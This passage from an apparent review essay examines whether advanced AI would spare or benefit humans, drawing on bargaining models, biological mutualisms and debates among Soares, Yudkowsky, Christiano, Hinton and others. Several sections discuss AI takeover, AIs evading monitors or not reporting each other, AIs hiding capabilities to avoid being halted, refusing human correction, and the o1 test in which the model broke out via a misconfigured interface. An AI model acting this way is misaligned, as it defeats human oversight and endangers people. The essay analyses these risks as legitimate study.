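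Suppose people could hold on to 15 per cent of the resources against a fully independent, uncaring AI, but would have to use them without its help. The AI would then gain from any deal that left people less than 15 per cent, including some that left them more than the 10 per cent they need. With equal bargaining power, the two sides would settle on about 7 per cent for people, which is better for them than a breakdown but below their baseline. People would have to be able to hold on to about 22 per cent for the bargain to return them to their baseline. Property that people can defend could therefore protect them even when their work was worthless, much as Hanson hopes. However, the AI would still prefer to have all the resources, and people would be protected only while they could defend their share.

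The model also makes human help all or nothing. People sustain the AI's full output if their share is at least *m* and add nothing if it is even slightly smaller. In practice an AI might keep the technicians it needed and stop supporting everyone else. Mohseni treats people as several groups, and the AI as several variants, only in later results.

The second party can be a human institution, such as a government, rather than a machine with its own goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had already argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, so its θ would rise even if every AI it used was perfectly obedient. The exchange condition then applies to the government, and α is how much the people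 who run it care about everyone else.

### Comparisons from biology

Biologists, like Mohseni, compare how each partner in a mutualism does with how it would do without the other, but they measure this in offspring rather than payoff. By the biological measure, farm chickens benefit greatly from people, because people breed so many of them. A human population that an AI kept large but miserable could also count as a partner in a mutualism, so even encouraging examples from nature may not mean that humans would be well off with AI.

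The main biological claim in Mohseni's paper, that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, comes from a 2006 review by the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms. Plants provide good evidence for it. Most have fungi in their roots that supply them with phosphorus and other nutrients. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues reconstructed the history of this partnership from records of 3,736 plant species and estimated that plants had abandoned it completely about 25 times. The loss was stable only where the plants had acquired other microbes that did the same job or another way of getting nutrients, such as catching insects.

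This supports the link between independence and breakdown, but it also shows that a partnership can last a very long time while the need for it remains. Most plant lineages have kept the fungi for over 350 million years, and in the reconstruction plants moved towards the partnership about ten times as readily as away from it. Some plants also seem to have lost the fungi before they found an alternative. Plants that had both tended not to keep both, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI would keep people on as a backup, although an AI, unlike a plant, could plan for emergencies.

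Mitochondria look like a better precedent for very unequal partners. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside larger cells, and they now supply most complex organisms with energy. They have lasted because the host cell needs what they do, but most of their genes have moved to its nucleus, which put the host in control of them.

At least one group of hosts stopped needing mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, where there is little oxygen. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that a search of its genome found no trace of the proteins that even very reduced mitochondria contain. Mitochondria normally help to make iron–sulphur clusters, small components that many essential proteins require. *Monocercomonoides* makes them with bacterial-type machinery, whose genes it apparently acquired from another organism.

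The order of events resembles step 2 of the argument. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* explains that a close relative has both the bacterial machinery and a remnant of a mitochondrion, so the replacement probably arrived before the original disappeared. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* confirmed the loss in three related species, dated it to about 100 million years ago, and described it as unique. Hosts can discard a partner this useful, but they have hardly ever done so because it is very hard to replace. Whether people would be as hard for an AI to replace is again the question about independence, which evidence from cells can't settle.

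Dependence can end faster than that. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes an experiment in which bacteria that relied on each other for amino acids were exposed to conditions that threatened both. The partnership broke down, and the paper suggests that becoming self-sufficient may be the best response when a partnership limits how well either side can adapt. People who repeatedly cut off an AI's supplies as leverage might similarly give the AI, or its owners, a stronger reason to find substitutes.

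Legumes such as beans and clover show how a partnership can survive cheating. Bacteria in their root nodules turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Some bacteria take the food but supply little nitrogen. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out that a plant takes months or years to reproduce while the bacteria can divide within hours, so cheats are much more likely to arise among the bacteria. The plant therefore needs to detect and sanction poor partners, for instance by sending less food to their nodules.

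AI systems also change much faster than people do, and Mohseni uses sanctions of this kind in a later result on competing AI variants. But a bean plant can punish a nodule because it controls the nodule's food, and people could do the same to an AI while they controlled its chips and electricity. Sanctions depend on that leverage and can't replace it once it is gone. They also have to be precise. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, note that a plant must respond to even small differences in service if a slightly worse partner could gain an advantage by holding back. How far legumes do this is uncertain. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* finds it clearer that they favour good strains from the start than that they actively penalise inefficient nodules.

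In a relationship with a much more capable AI, people would be in the position of a domesticated species. Such species have lasted because the stronger partner controls their reproduction and care. Unlike Hume's creatures, they are often well fed and protected, but the stronger partner sets the terms they live on and can change them when a substitute appears, as happened with horses.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses examples from nature to argue more hopefully that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals usually end up in mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. That may well be true when both agents are powerful, as the post describes them. Mohseni's model gives similar results while both sides have leverage, but bleaker ones once one side has lost it.

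People and AI might also stop being two separate parties. In September 2026 a working group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, discussed whether they might combine into something new, as separate organisms have occasionally done. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* quotes one of the organisers, James Evans, as saying that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". If the two shared a single fate, they would have no resources to divide and nothing to bargain over. But one of the institute's examples of such a merger is the complex cell, and the bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes to the host. A merger would protect people only if the result still gave weight to what is good for them.

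## Whether an AI that gains nothing from humans would spare them

Suppose people have no leverage over an AI because it can run and repair everything it depends on, nobody can hurt it, and nothing people make is worth the energy they use. The AI might leave them alone because it has no use for anything they own. It might want what they own but spare them anyway, although this would slightly hinder its other aims. Or it might displace them by taking the land, energy and materials they live on.

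If the AI left people alone, they could keep their no-interaction baseline, though the mutualism would be over. If it displaced them, they would end up far below that baseline. The AI could do this without being hostile, just as a builder can drain a pond without disliking the frogs in it.

### An indifferent AI and the Sun

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI that didn't care at all about people or any other sentient life would take Earth's energy as long as collecting it yielded more than it used. A common objection is that Earth holds a tiny part of the universe's resources, so the AI could mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that the AI could do both. It could also kill people indirectly by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would make Earth freeze.

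One of his figures suggests that an AI would gain little energy from burning living things. He recalls, without having rechecked it, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning everything alive on Earth would therefore give an AI about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. That might still interest an AI trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range, but the sunlight is worth far more.

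Yudkowsky calculates that Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output, so an AI collecting the Sun's energy would lose that fraction of it by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it. By this analogy, an AI that could easily spare the sunlight would still do so only if it had some reason to.

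The comparison is a reply to the argument that the solar system is so large that even an uncaring AI would leave Earth alone. It doesn't show that an AI would be uncaring. If an AI did want to keep people alive, it would need very little energy to do so. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

But an AI might be satisfied with a few gigawatts and never build the collectors. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had to break into a program in a security test. A fault in the test kept the program from starting, so o1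 found a badly configured control interface, started a new copy of the program, and made it print the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might build a tireless one, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

This is better evidence of persistence than of a drive to acquire resources. The model did what it took to finish a task, and then the task ended. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, competes for every pawn but pursues nothing outside the game. His argument about companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on what any one system is like. If a hundred AIs were content with a little sunlight and one wanted all of it, that one would take it unless the others stopped it.

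### Easier to harm, but less worth harming

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. He compares people in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anything a modern person wants, because there are few of them and they don't run any governments. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

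This is a good answer to the fear that an AI would see people as a threat, but not to Bostrom's other worry, that the AI would want their resources. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to farmers, herders and miners, and being harmless did not help them keep it.

Barnett acknowledges the problem using the example of wild animals. People kill them by clearing forests because protecting them would be costly. He expects people to fare better than wild animals, partly because people can negotiate and keep agreements. They might also enhance themselves enough to stay competitive. AIs might adopt a norm against harming weaker agents because each expects stronger AIs to overtake it, much as people support protection for the elderly because they expect to grow old.

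The ability to keep agreements is little help to people with nothing to offer. Enhancement would give some people leverage again but do little for the rest. The norm is more promising because it could restrain even a selfish AI. But the AI would have to believe both that stronger AIs were coming and that they would treat it according to how it had treated people. An AI that could prevent rivals from arising wouldn't need the norm, and AIs that did need it could agree to protect one another and leave people out.

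One commenter on the post uses the same bargaining logic to argue that as people became less able to do damage in a war, the settlement an AI would offer to avoid one would shrink, until it offered them only a painless death if they didn't resist. Barnett thinks that even with AIs extorting money from them, people would be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger. He says he hasn't fully defended this view, which again depends on people getting a share of that economy.

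### A ruler that lives off its subjects

Self-interest might also restrain an AI that people could not resist. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which people own. If governments are able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections from the model one at a time.

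If an AI too strong to punish has rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If it has no rivals, people can't leave, but those who lose everything have little reason to go on producing. In both cases a patient AI takes less than it could. Suppose it can seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 20 in each later year, or take 60 every year. It does better with the steady 60 if it values each year's zinc more than half as much as the previous year's.

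Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything from people. They respond by producing only what they need for themselves, which isn't worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance, and if it is too impatient to do that, it ignores them. He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

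Even the better outcomes can be bad for people. The AI that takes 60 tonnes a year gives nothing in return. Thompson says the same logic applies to slavery, where an owner feeds and educates slaves only as far as this raises their output. And the threat to stop producing works only if the AI can't force people to work.

A more basic limitation is that the AI in these cases wants what people produce. Suppose it could instead spend the equivalent of 500 tonnes on machines that would extract 150 tonnes a year from the same deposits, starting next year. By displacing the people there, it would get 90 tonnes a year more than it had collected by taxing them. If it valued each year half as much as the one before, those gains would be worth only 90 tonnes to it now, less than the 500 it would have to spend, so it would keep the people. If it valued each year at 99 per cent of the one before, they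 would be worth 8,910 tonnes, and it would replace the people. A patient AI would therefore be more likely to replace people in this case, whereas patience protects them in Thompson's model.

Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI in one paragraph. He expects it to have little reason to steal and suggests that people could pay it to limit pollution and other side effects, though it is hard to see what they could pay it with. But he describes this AI as indifferent to the resources people hold, and Soares and Yudkowsky deny that it would be.

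### What sparing people would cost

Once an AI has no selfish reason to keep humans alive, whether it spares them depends heavily on how many resources it would give up by doing so. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth.

An AI that spared humans would lose resources mainly through delay. Building up its industry as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping the planet livable would slow the AI down by something like a month. If the resources within its reach shrink over roughly ten billion years as galaxies recede, a month's delay would lose it about one part in a hundred billion. He thinks that guarding against human interference would take even less, much less than a trillionth of the resources of even a moderately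 advanced civilisation.

If sparing humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference for doing so might be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on many aims they care little about, such as avoiding the deaths of strangers. He expects training to give AIs a messy set of preferences, which could easily include slight concern for the civilisation that created them. An AI might also spare people as a precaution, in case it was inside a simulation whose makers rewarded kindness.

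An AI's weak preferences can also work against people. Christiano notes that an AI might slightly dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, and thinks wars between AIs or the violence of the takeover itself are more likely causes than complete indifference.

Soares answered that his post was about an AI with no concern for humans, and that he wasn't confident humans would end up with nothing. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thinks that making an AI care even a little about humans themselves, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano finds it hard to see why anyone would be so sure of that.

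### How much care is enough

Christiano's view that slight care may be enough and the result in Mohseni's model that an AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned can both be right. The minimum alignment in that model depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the share of resources people need. If that share is very small, the product stays small, and slight care may be enough, until the AI becomes very capable.

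Suppose people need one billionth of everything the AI can reach. The middle column of the table gives the minimum alignment in Mohseni's model, where every extra unit of output matters to the AI as much as the last. The right-hand column gives the minimum if each doubling of output matters equally instead, so extra units matter less as the AI gets richer.

| Capability | Every unit matters equally | Every doubling matters equally |
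|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000000016 |
| 1 million | 0.0016 | 0.0000000016 |
| 1 billion | 0.61 | 0.0000000016 |
| 1 trillion | 0.9994 | 0.0000000016 |

At a capability of 1,000, the AI loses a millionth of a unit of output by sparing people, and almost any care for them outweighs that. At a capability of a trillion, the same share, a billionth of its output, is 1,000 units, while the benefit to people is no larger than before. In the right-hand column, the AI loses a billionth of its output in every row, and that loss always matters equally little to it. Changing the units would again change the figures, but not the difference between the columns.

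The size of the universe helps people only in the second case. If the AI's territory doubles, the share people need halves, but the AI's total output doubles, so it gives up the same amount of output for them. An AI that cared about every unit would be no more willing to give some up because it had plenty of others. "A billionth of its resources" sounds small because most people think of generosity as a fraction of income.

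Some human generosity does grow with wealth. A woman who gives a thousandth of her salary to the local theatre gives more after a promotion. But if she values an evening there at ten euros and would enjoy something else more for the same money, she never goes, however rich she becomes. Christiano has the first kind of caring in mind, while Yudkowsky expects AIs to behave more like the woman choosing how to spend her evening.

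Yudkowsky argues that if training gave an AI a jumble of a hundred wants, at least one of them could probably always use more energy. That seems plausible, but the AI could divide its resources among those wants in different ways. If it chose whatever gave the highest total value, the want that could always use more might take nearly everything. If it reserved part of its budget for each want, it could still spend something on people even if it cared about them only slightly.

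Current behaviour is a poor guide to whether an AI would spare humans if it gained nothing from them. An AI that does favours when they take a few seconds of computing might be less generous if a favour meant giving up a star's energy output. Yudkowsky similarly argues that easygoing people may seem to have no ambition to run the universe only because nobody has offered it to them.

### What slight care would buy

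Even an AI that spent a billionth of its resources on people might not spend it as they would choose. Soares compares it to humans who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They would change nature so much that the result might be only an imitation of it. Similarly, an AI with a slight liking for something like humanity might replace people with creatures it liked better. To protect existing people, it would have to give some weight to their wishes.

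Those wishes may include being able to correct the AI. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people who want only to consume are cheap to satisfy, so that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. He then considers people who also value control, and for whom no amount of wealth would make up for losing all of it. If the AI has all the bargaining power and its goal is fully met, its alignment must be at least

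- *ρ* / (*ρ* + *c*)

where *c* is the weight people put on control and *ρ* is the chance that they use full control to correct the AI. If control makes up half of what people value and they would intervene 10 per cent of the time, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17. If they would certainly intervene, it needs 0.67. More effective oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more, because accepting the oversight costs it more. This minimum doesn't rise with capability, but it doesn't become negligible either. An AI might give people a comfortable reserve out of very slight care and still refuse to let them govern it.

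### Whether care would last

An AI that sets aside fewer resources for people has more with which to grow. Mohseni considers AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Under this assumption, uncaring variants take over unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share of resources that caring variants give up. A penalty is any loss, including a developer retiring the system or customers leaving it.

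Suppose caring AIs leave people 10 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch an uncaring AI 20 per cent of the time and take 60 per cent of what it has, it loses 12 per cent on average, more than a caring AI gives up, so uncaring AIs die out. If AIs get better at hiding and monitors catch uncaring ones only 15 per cent of the time, the average loss falls to 9 per cent and uncaring AIs spread. The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because uncaring AIs don't report each other. In that case, even with the original 20 per cent detection rate, uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than a sixth of the population.

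Several caring AIs would not necessarily be safer than one. In Mohseni's model, each of them benefits when another provides for people, so the one that cares most is the first to use its resources this way. The others keep theirs and grow faster. One well-aligned AI is therefore not enough to keep people securely above their baseline while less caring AIs compete with it.

If sparing people took only a billionth of an AI's resources, an expected penalty of the same size would be enough to make it worthwhile, and even without a penalty, uncaring AIs would gain ground extremely slowly. But a delay that matters little over billions of years can matter a lot during a race. If the AIs' industries double every month, an AI that waits a month to avoid ruining the climate ends up half the size of a rival that doesn't. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely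 reason humanity would die after a takeover. His estimate of the resources needed to spare people in the long run is therefore most reassuring if one AI, or a group that can keep its agreements, is already secure.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a broader evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection because they will vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He predicts that competitive pressure will lead companies and armies to favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection usually favours selfishness towards other species, so he expects successful AIs to be selfish towards people.

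The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the development of AI looks more like domestication. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding the tame ones, and developers can likewise copy obedient AIs and discard the rest. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could become dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

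This is a good reply as long as developers decide which AIs get copied and can tell which ones are tame. Mohseni counts developers' choices among the penalties, so his model allows for domestication. But people who have lost all leverage no longer choose which AIs get copied. They could then depend only on whatever tameness earlier selection had produced, and on whether the AIs themselves preserved it.

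An AI that had defeated every rival and made exact copies of itself would not face this kind of selection, because there would be no uncaring variants to spread. If it cared about people, it could keep caring as long as its goals stayed the same. Soares expects a single AI to win quickly, which would make its attitude to people more durable, whether caring or not. Christiano takes more seriously the possibility of long conflicts between AIs, in which an AI might have to give up any kindness that slowed it down.

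### Hinton's mothers

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton argued that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, CNN reported. He doubted that people could keep AI submissive once it was much smarter than them, because it would find ways around their controls. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct into a machine.

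Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's comparison. She wanted AI to preserve human dignity and agency, which is hard to reconcile with treating people as infants. A good mother responds to her baby's cries, but she also decides where it lives and takes away what it shouldn't have. People in the baby's position would be protected but have little say in how they live, and they might never outgrow that dependence as babies do.

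Soares would agree that an AI that enjoyed having people around wouldn't kill them, but he objects that nobody knows how to make one, and that naming the maternal instinct doesn't show how to build it into an AI. Mothers also usually reserve this devotion for their own children. An AI that felt it only towards its developer's customers would leave most of humanity unprotected.

The comparison is weakest on whether the care would last. Natural selection maintains maternal care because children carry their mother's genes, so mothers who look after their babies tend to have more descendants. Looking after people would not help an AI produce more copies of itself unless people or other AIs rewarded it with resources or chose to copy it. Developers can provide that reward while they control which systems run. Once they lose that control, an AI's care for people would have to survive without the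 reproductive advantage that maintains maternal care in animals.

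## Whether an advanced AI could be unable to benefit humans

A more capable AI could generally do more for people. Training a system on new tasks can make it worse at old ones, but a superintelligence would by definition be far better than humans at practically every task, including useful ones such as designing vaccines. If it did people no good, it would almost certainly be able to help but not doing so.

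Helping people doesn't require getting anything back from them. Most blood donors never meet the patient. Parents feed a baby for years before it can do anything useful, and most would carry on if it never could. Money that a merchant left for a school in 1600 may still pay for lessons, although the pupils can do nothing for him. The patient, the baby and the pupils all benefit, even though none of these relationships is a mutualism. The school's endowment can keep helping pupils even after any goodwill is gone, as long as the trustees follow the merchant's instructions and a court would make them do so.

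A very capable AI could still fail to benefit people for any of four reasons. It might neither need people nor care about them, and so have no reason to help. There might be no deal that both sides would accept. Its help might come with losses that outweigh the gains, or it might reach only some people.

### Deals that people would refuse

Exchange between people and an AI that doesn't care about them stops being mutually beneficial once their contribution is worth less to the AI than the share of resources they need. But people can lose an AI's help even when a deal that would benefit both sides is possible, because they don't trust the AI to keep it.

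Mohseni illustrates this with a two-period example. In the first period, while the AI is weak, people can either halt its development and keep their current terms, or let it become fifty times more capable and bargain again. Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI gave no weight to people, people halted its development in 65 per cent of cases, even though a later deal could have made at least one side better off and neither worse off.

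With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent because the more caring AI left people all the resources in the first period, so they had more to lose by letting it develop. The figure fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. These percentages depend on invented numbers, but they show that people could have more reason to halt a fairly benevolent AI than an indifferent one.

The AI could avoid being halted by binding itself in advance to acceptable terms, if anyone could still enforce them later.

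The prospect of being halted also gives an AI a reason to hide what it can do. Mohseni considers people who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding their ability, all of them hide it, including those that care about people. An AI that had found a cure for cancer might then keep it secret, because publishing it would reveal the AI's ability.

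### Richer but worse off

People might accept an AI's help and regret what they gave up for it. For the people in Mohseni's model who value the power to correct the AI as well as consumption, the payoff is

- (1 − *c*) × consumption + *c* × control

where *c* is the weight they put on control. Control runs from 0 to 1, and Mohseni counts people as having all of it before AI.

Suppose consumption was worth 0.632 before AI and can never be worth more than 1, as in the bargaining example. If people care equally about consumption and control, their payoff before AI was 0.816. An AI that gave them everything they could consume but took away all their control would reduce their payoff to 0.5, leaving them worse off even though they would be richer than anyone has ever been.

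| Weight on control | Payoff before AI | Payoff with maximum consumption and no control | Control they must keep to be as well off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 91% |

With these numbers, no gain in consumption can make up for losing all control if the weight on control exceeds about 0.27. Mohseni assumes that the weight people put on control is high enough for this to hold, but nobody has measured that weight.

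The result also depends on the assumption that people had full control before AI. There was no AI to correct then, so the assumption makes more sense if "control" means influence over the future in general. Humanity as a whole may have had nearly all of that influence, but a typical citizen had very little. If people had only 30 per cent of the control they wanted before AI, their payoff in the middle case was 0.47, low enough that wealth alone could make them better off.

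Even someone who doesn't value control for its own sake has a reason to keep some, because she could use it to recover the wealth if the AI later took it back. How much she loses by handing over decisions therefore depends on whether she can reverse the handover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Both conditions could be met while a parliament still voted on laws, if its members could no longer judge the laws or get anyone to carry out different ones.

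### When nobody's effort is needed

Human effort could also lose its practical purpose, even if people kept control and the AI did exactly what they wanted. Bostrom (2024) calls this condition "post-instrumental" in *Deep Utopia*, which imagines that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well.

In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture that prepared them for leisure and made more room for art, sport, nature and conversation. In "deep redundancy", people no longer need to make an effort even for their own benefit. Tiny machines could keep a person fit while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain to teach her Greek, so she would have no practical reason to exercise or study.

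The achievement of doing something oneself is the closest thing to a benefit that an AI could not provide. An AI could carry a climber to a summit, but it couldn't give her the achievement of having climbed there. It could still let her climb the mountain herself, as people already do on mountains that have cable cars. Bostrom adds that an AI could design absorbing tasks for people, which he calls "artificial purpose".

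Being needed is harder to preserve. If a doctor knows that an AI would treat her patient better, she can treat him herself only by giving him worse care. Hammerton reports that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life involves producing something of value, which people in deep utopia could no longer do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, with better opportunities to do so than now, and he asks why that isn't enough. He also argues that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning.

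Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends his theory of meaning against its rivals nor explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning. Without knowing how to weigh them, nobody can say whether people in deep utopia would be better off overall.

The loss may be smaller than it seems, because people can be needed without being the best at something. A girl may want her father to read to her even if someone else reads better. The gains could also be very large. Someone whom AI saved from dying at 40 would probably still be glad of it at 60, even if she had no useful work. *Deep Utopia* gives a reason to expect people to lose something valuable, but not to expect them to lose more than they gain.

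### Which people keep leverage

Even if an AI depends completely on human labour, workers can lose their leverage by competing with one another. Suppose an AI has to shut down unless a crew maintains its cooling plant, and two equally good crews could do the job. Without this work, each crew would make 200 euros a day. If one crew asks for 900, the other can get the job by asking for 800. They undercut each other until the price is close to 200, well below the 600 each crew earned before AI.

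Mohseni proves a general version of this result. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the work. The crews could do better by bargaining together, provided that neither made a separate deal and the AI couldn't train a third crew. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

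Brynjolfsson (2022) similarly argues in *The Turing Trap* that someone who controls an asset a company can't do without can demand a higher income and a say in its decisions. In his view, useful knowledge was such an asset for most of history. Millions of people held it and nobody could buy it outright, so economic power was spread out too. Once machines hold the knowledge, he argues, a few owners can collect it. He therefore wants developers to build AI that lets people do new things instead of AI that copies what they already do.

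Chips and data centres could give humans lasting leverage over an AI, because it can't run without them. A government that could cut off the supply would have a strong bargaining position against a misaligned AI. But the leverage would belong to that government, or to whichever companies controlled the supply, and other people would benefit only if they used it on others' behalf.

Mohseni calculates an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about this elite at all, the elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is about 92 per cent independent. For everyone else to stay above theirs, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when it is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90 per cent independent. An average over the whole population could therefore look good even if most people were worse off than before AI.

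The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a breakdown. If the majority had both of the elite's advantages, it would need no care from a half-independent AI. The example therefore doesn't show that controlling computing is a bad idea. But it does mean that concentrating chips in a few hands could leave most people depending on whoever has them, even if it made a dangerous AI easier to stop.

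### AI as a tool of its owners

The cases so far involve an AI with aims of its own. If the AI remains an obedient tool, everyone else has to bargain with the people who control it. Once those people no longer need anyone else's work, everyone else depends on their goodwill. Such an AI could cure diseases for its owners and do nothing for anyone they chose to exclude.

Human owners might be easier to satisfy than an AI with an insatiable goal, since a person can consume only so much. But companies and governments compete. A government that spends its AI revenue on pensions has less left for its army than a rival that doesn't, so even fairly generous leaders might feel unable to share.

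Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which Mohseni cites, compares this situation with that of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work gains much more from their health and education than one funded by oil, and Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI to have even less reason to invest in people. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, an objection Drago and Laine anticipate, but somebody also needs a reason to pay for the schools.

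One suggested warning sign is governments starting to rely on AI companies for revenue as some now rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022.

Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person and were both very poor in the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile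 with Oman's figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They find Norway more encouraging, because its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. But Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, so its example is most useful to countries that already have both.

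### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument from governments to markets and culture. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income, so companies mostly make things people want and can afford. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives.

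If machines replaced workers, officials and police, this second kind of influence would disappear, and voting and shopping would also count for less. Each company or ministry would hand work to machines because its competitors were doing so, without any AI having to seek power or disobey anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live better than they do now while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Whether they are better off overall depends on how much they value control. In the absolute case, AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

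People could lose influence even before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects that human workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outperform people working alone, competition could favour the teams even if an assistant steers its users towards work that doesn't reflect their values.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, calls the argument for economic disempowerment "unconvincing as stated". One objection is that people could own shares in AI companies, or that governments could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but reply that redistribution only moves the problem, because people who live on government payments depend on the government and have no economic leverage over it. Brynjolfsson likewise warns that people living on redistributed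 income would be in a weak position if those in control decided to stop paying.

This reply shows that redistribution could be fragile, but not that it would fail. Pensioners also live largely on income that others could vote to cut, and they do fairly well because they vote. Their protection depends on elections deciding who governs, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last once a government no longer needed its citizens.

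Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that the feedback in them only makes things worse, whereas societies often push back. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared, and the belief that AI is about to replace everyone could cause an upheaval before any AI was able to cause one.

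Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI could help governments prevent protests. But Jedlička is right that the outcome is less certain than a steady decline would suggest. People have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, so they would have a better chance of winning an early conflict. His argument makes a wider range of futures plausible, but it doesn't show that people would win.

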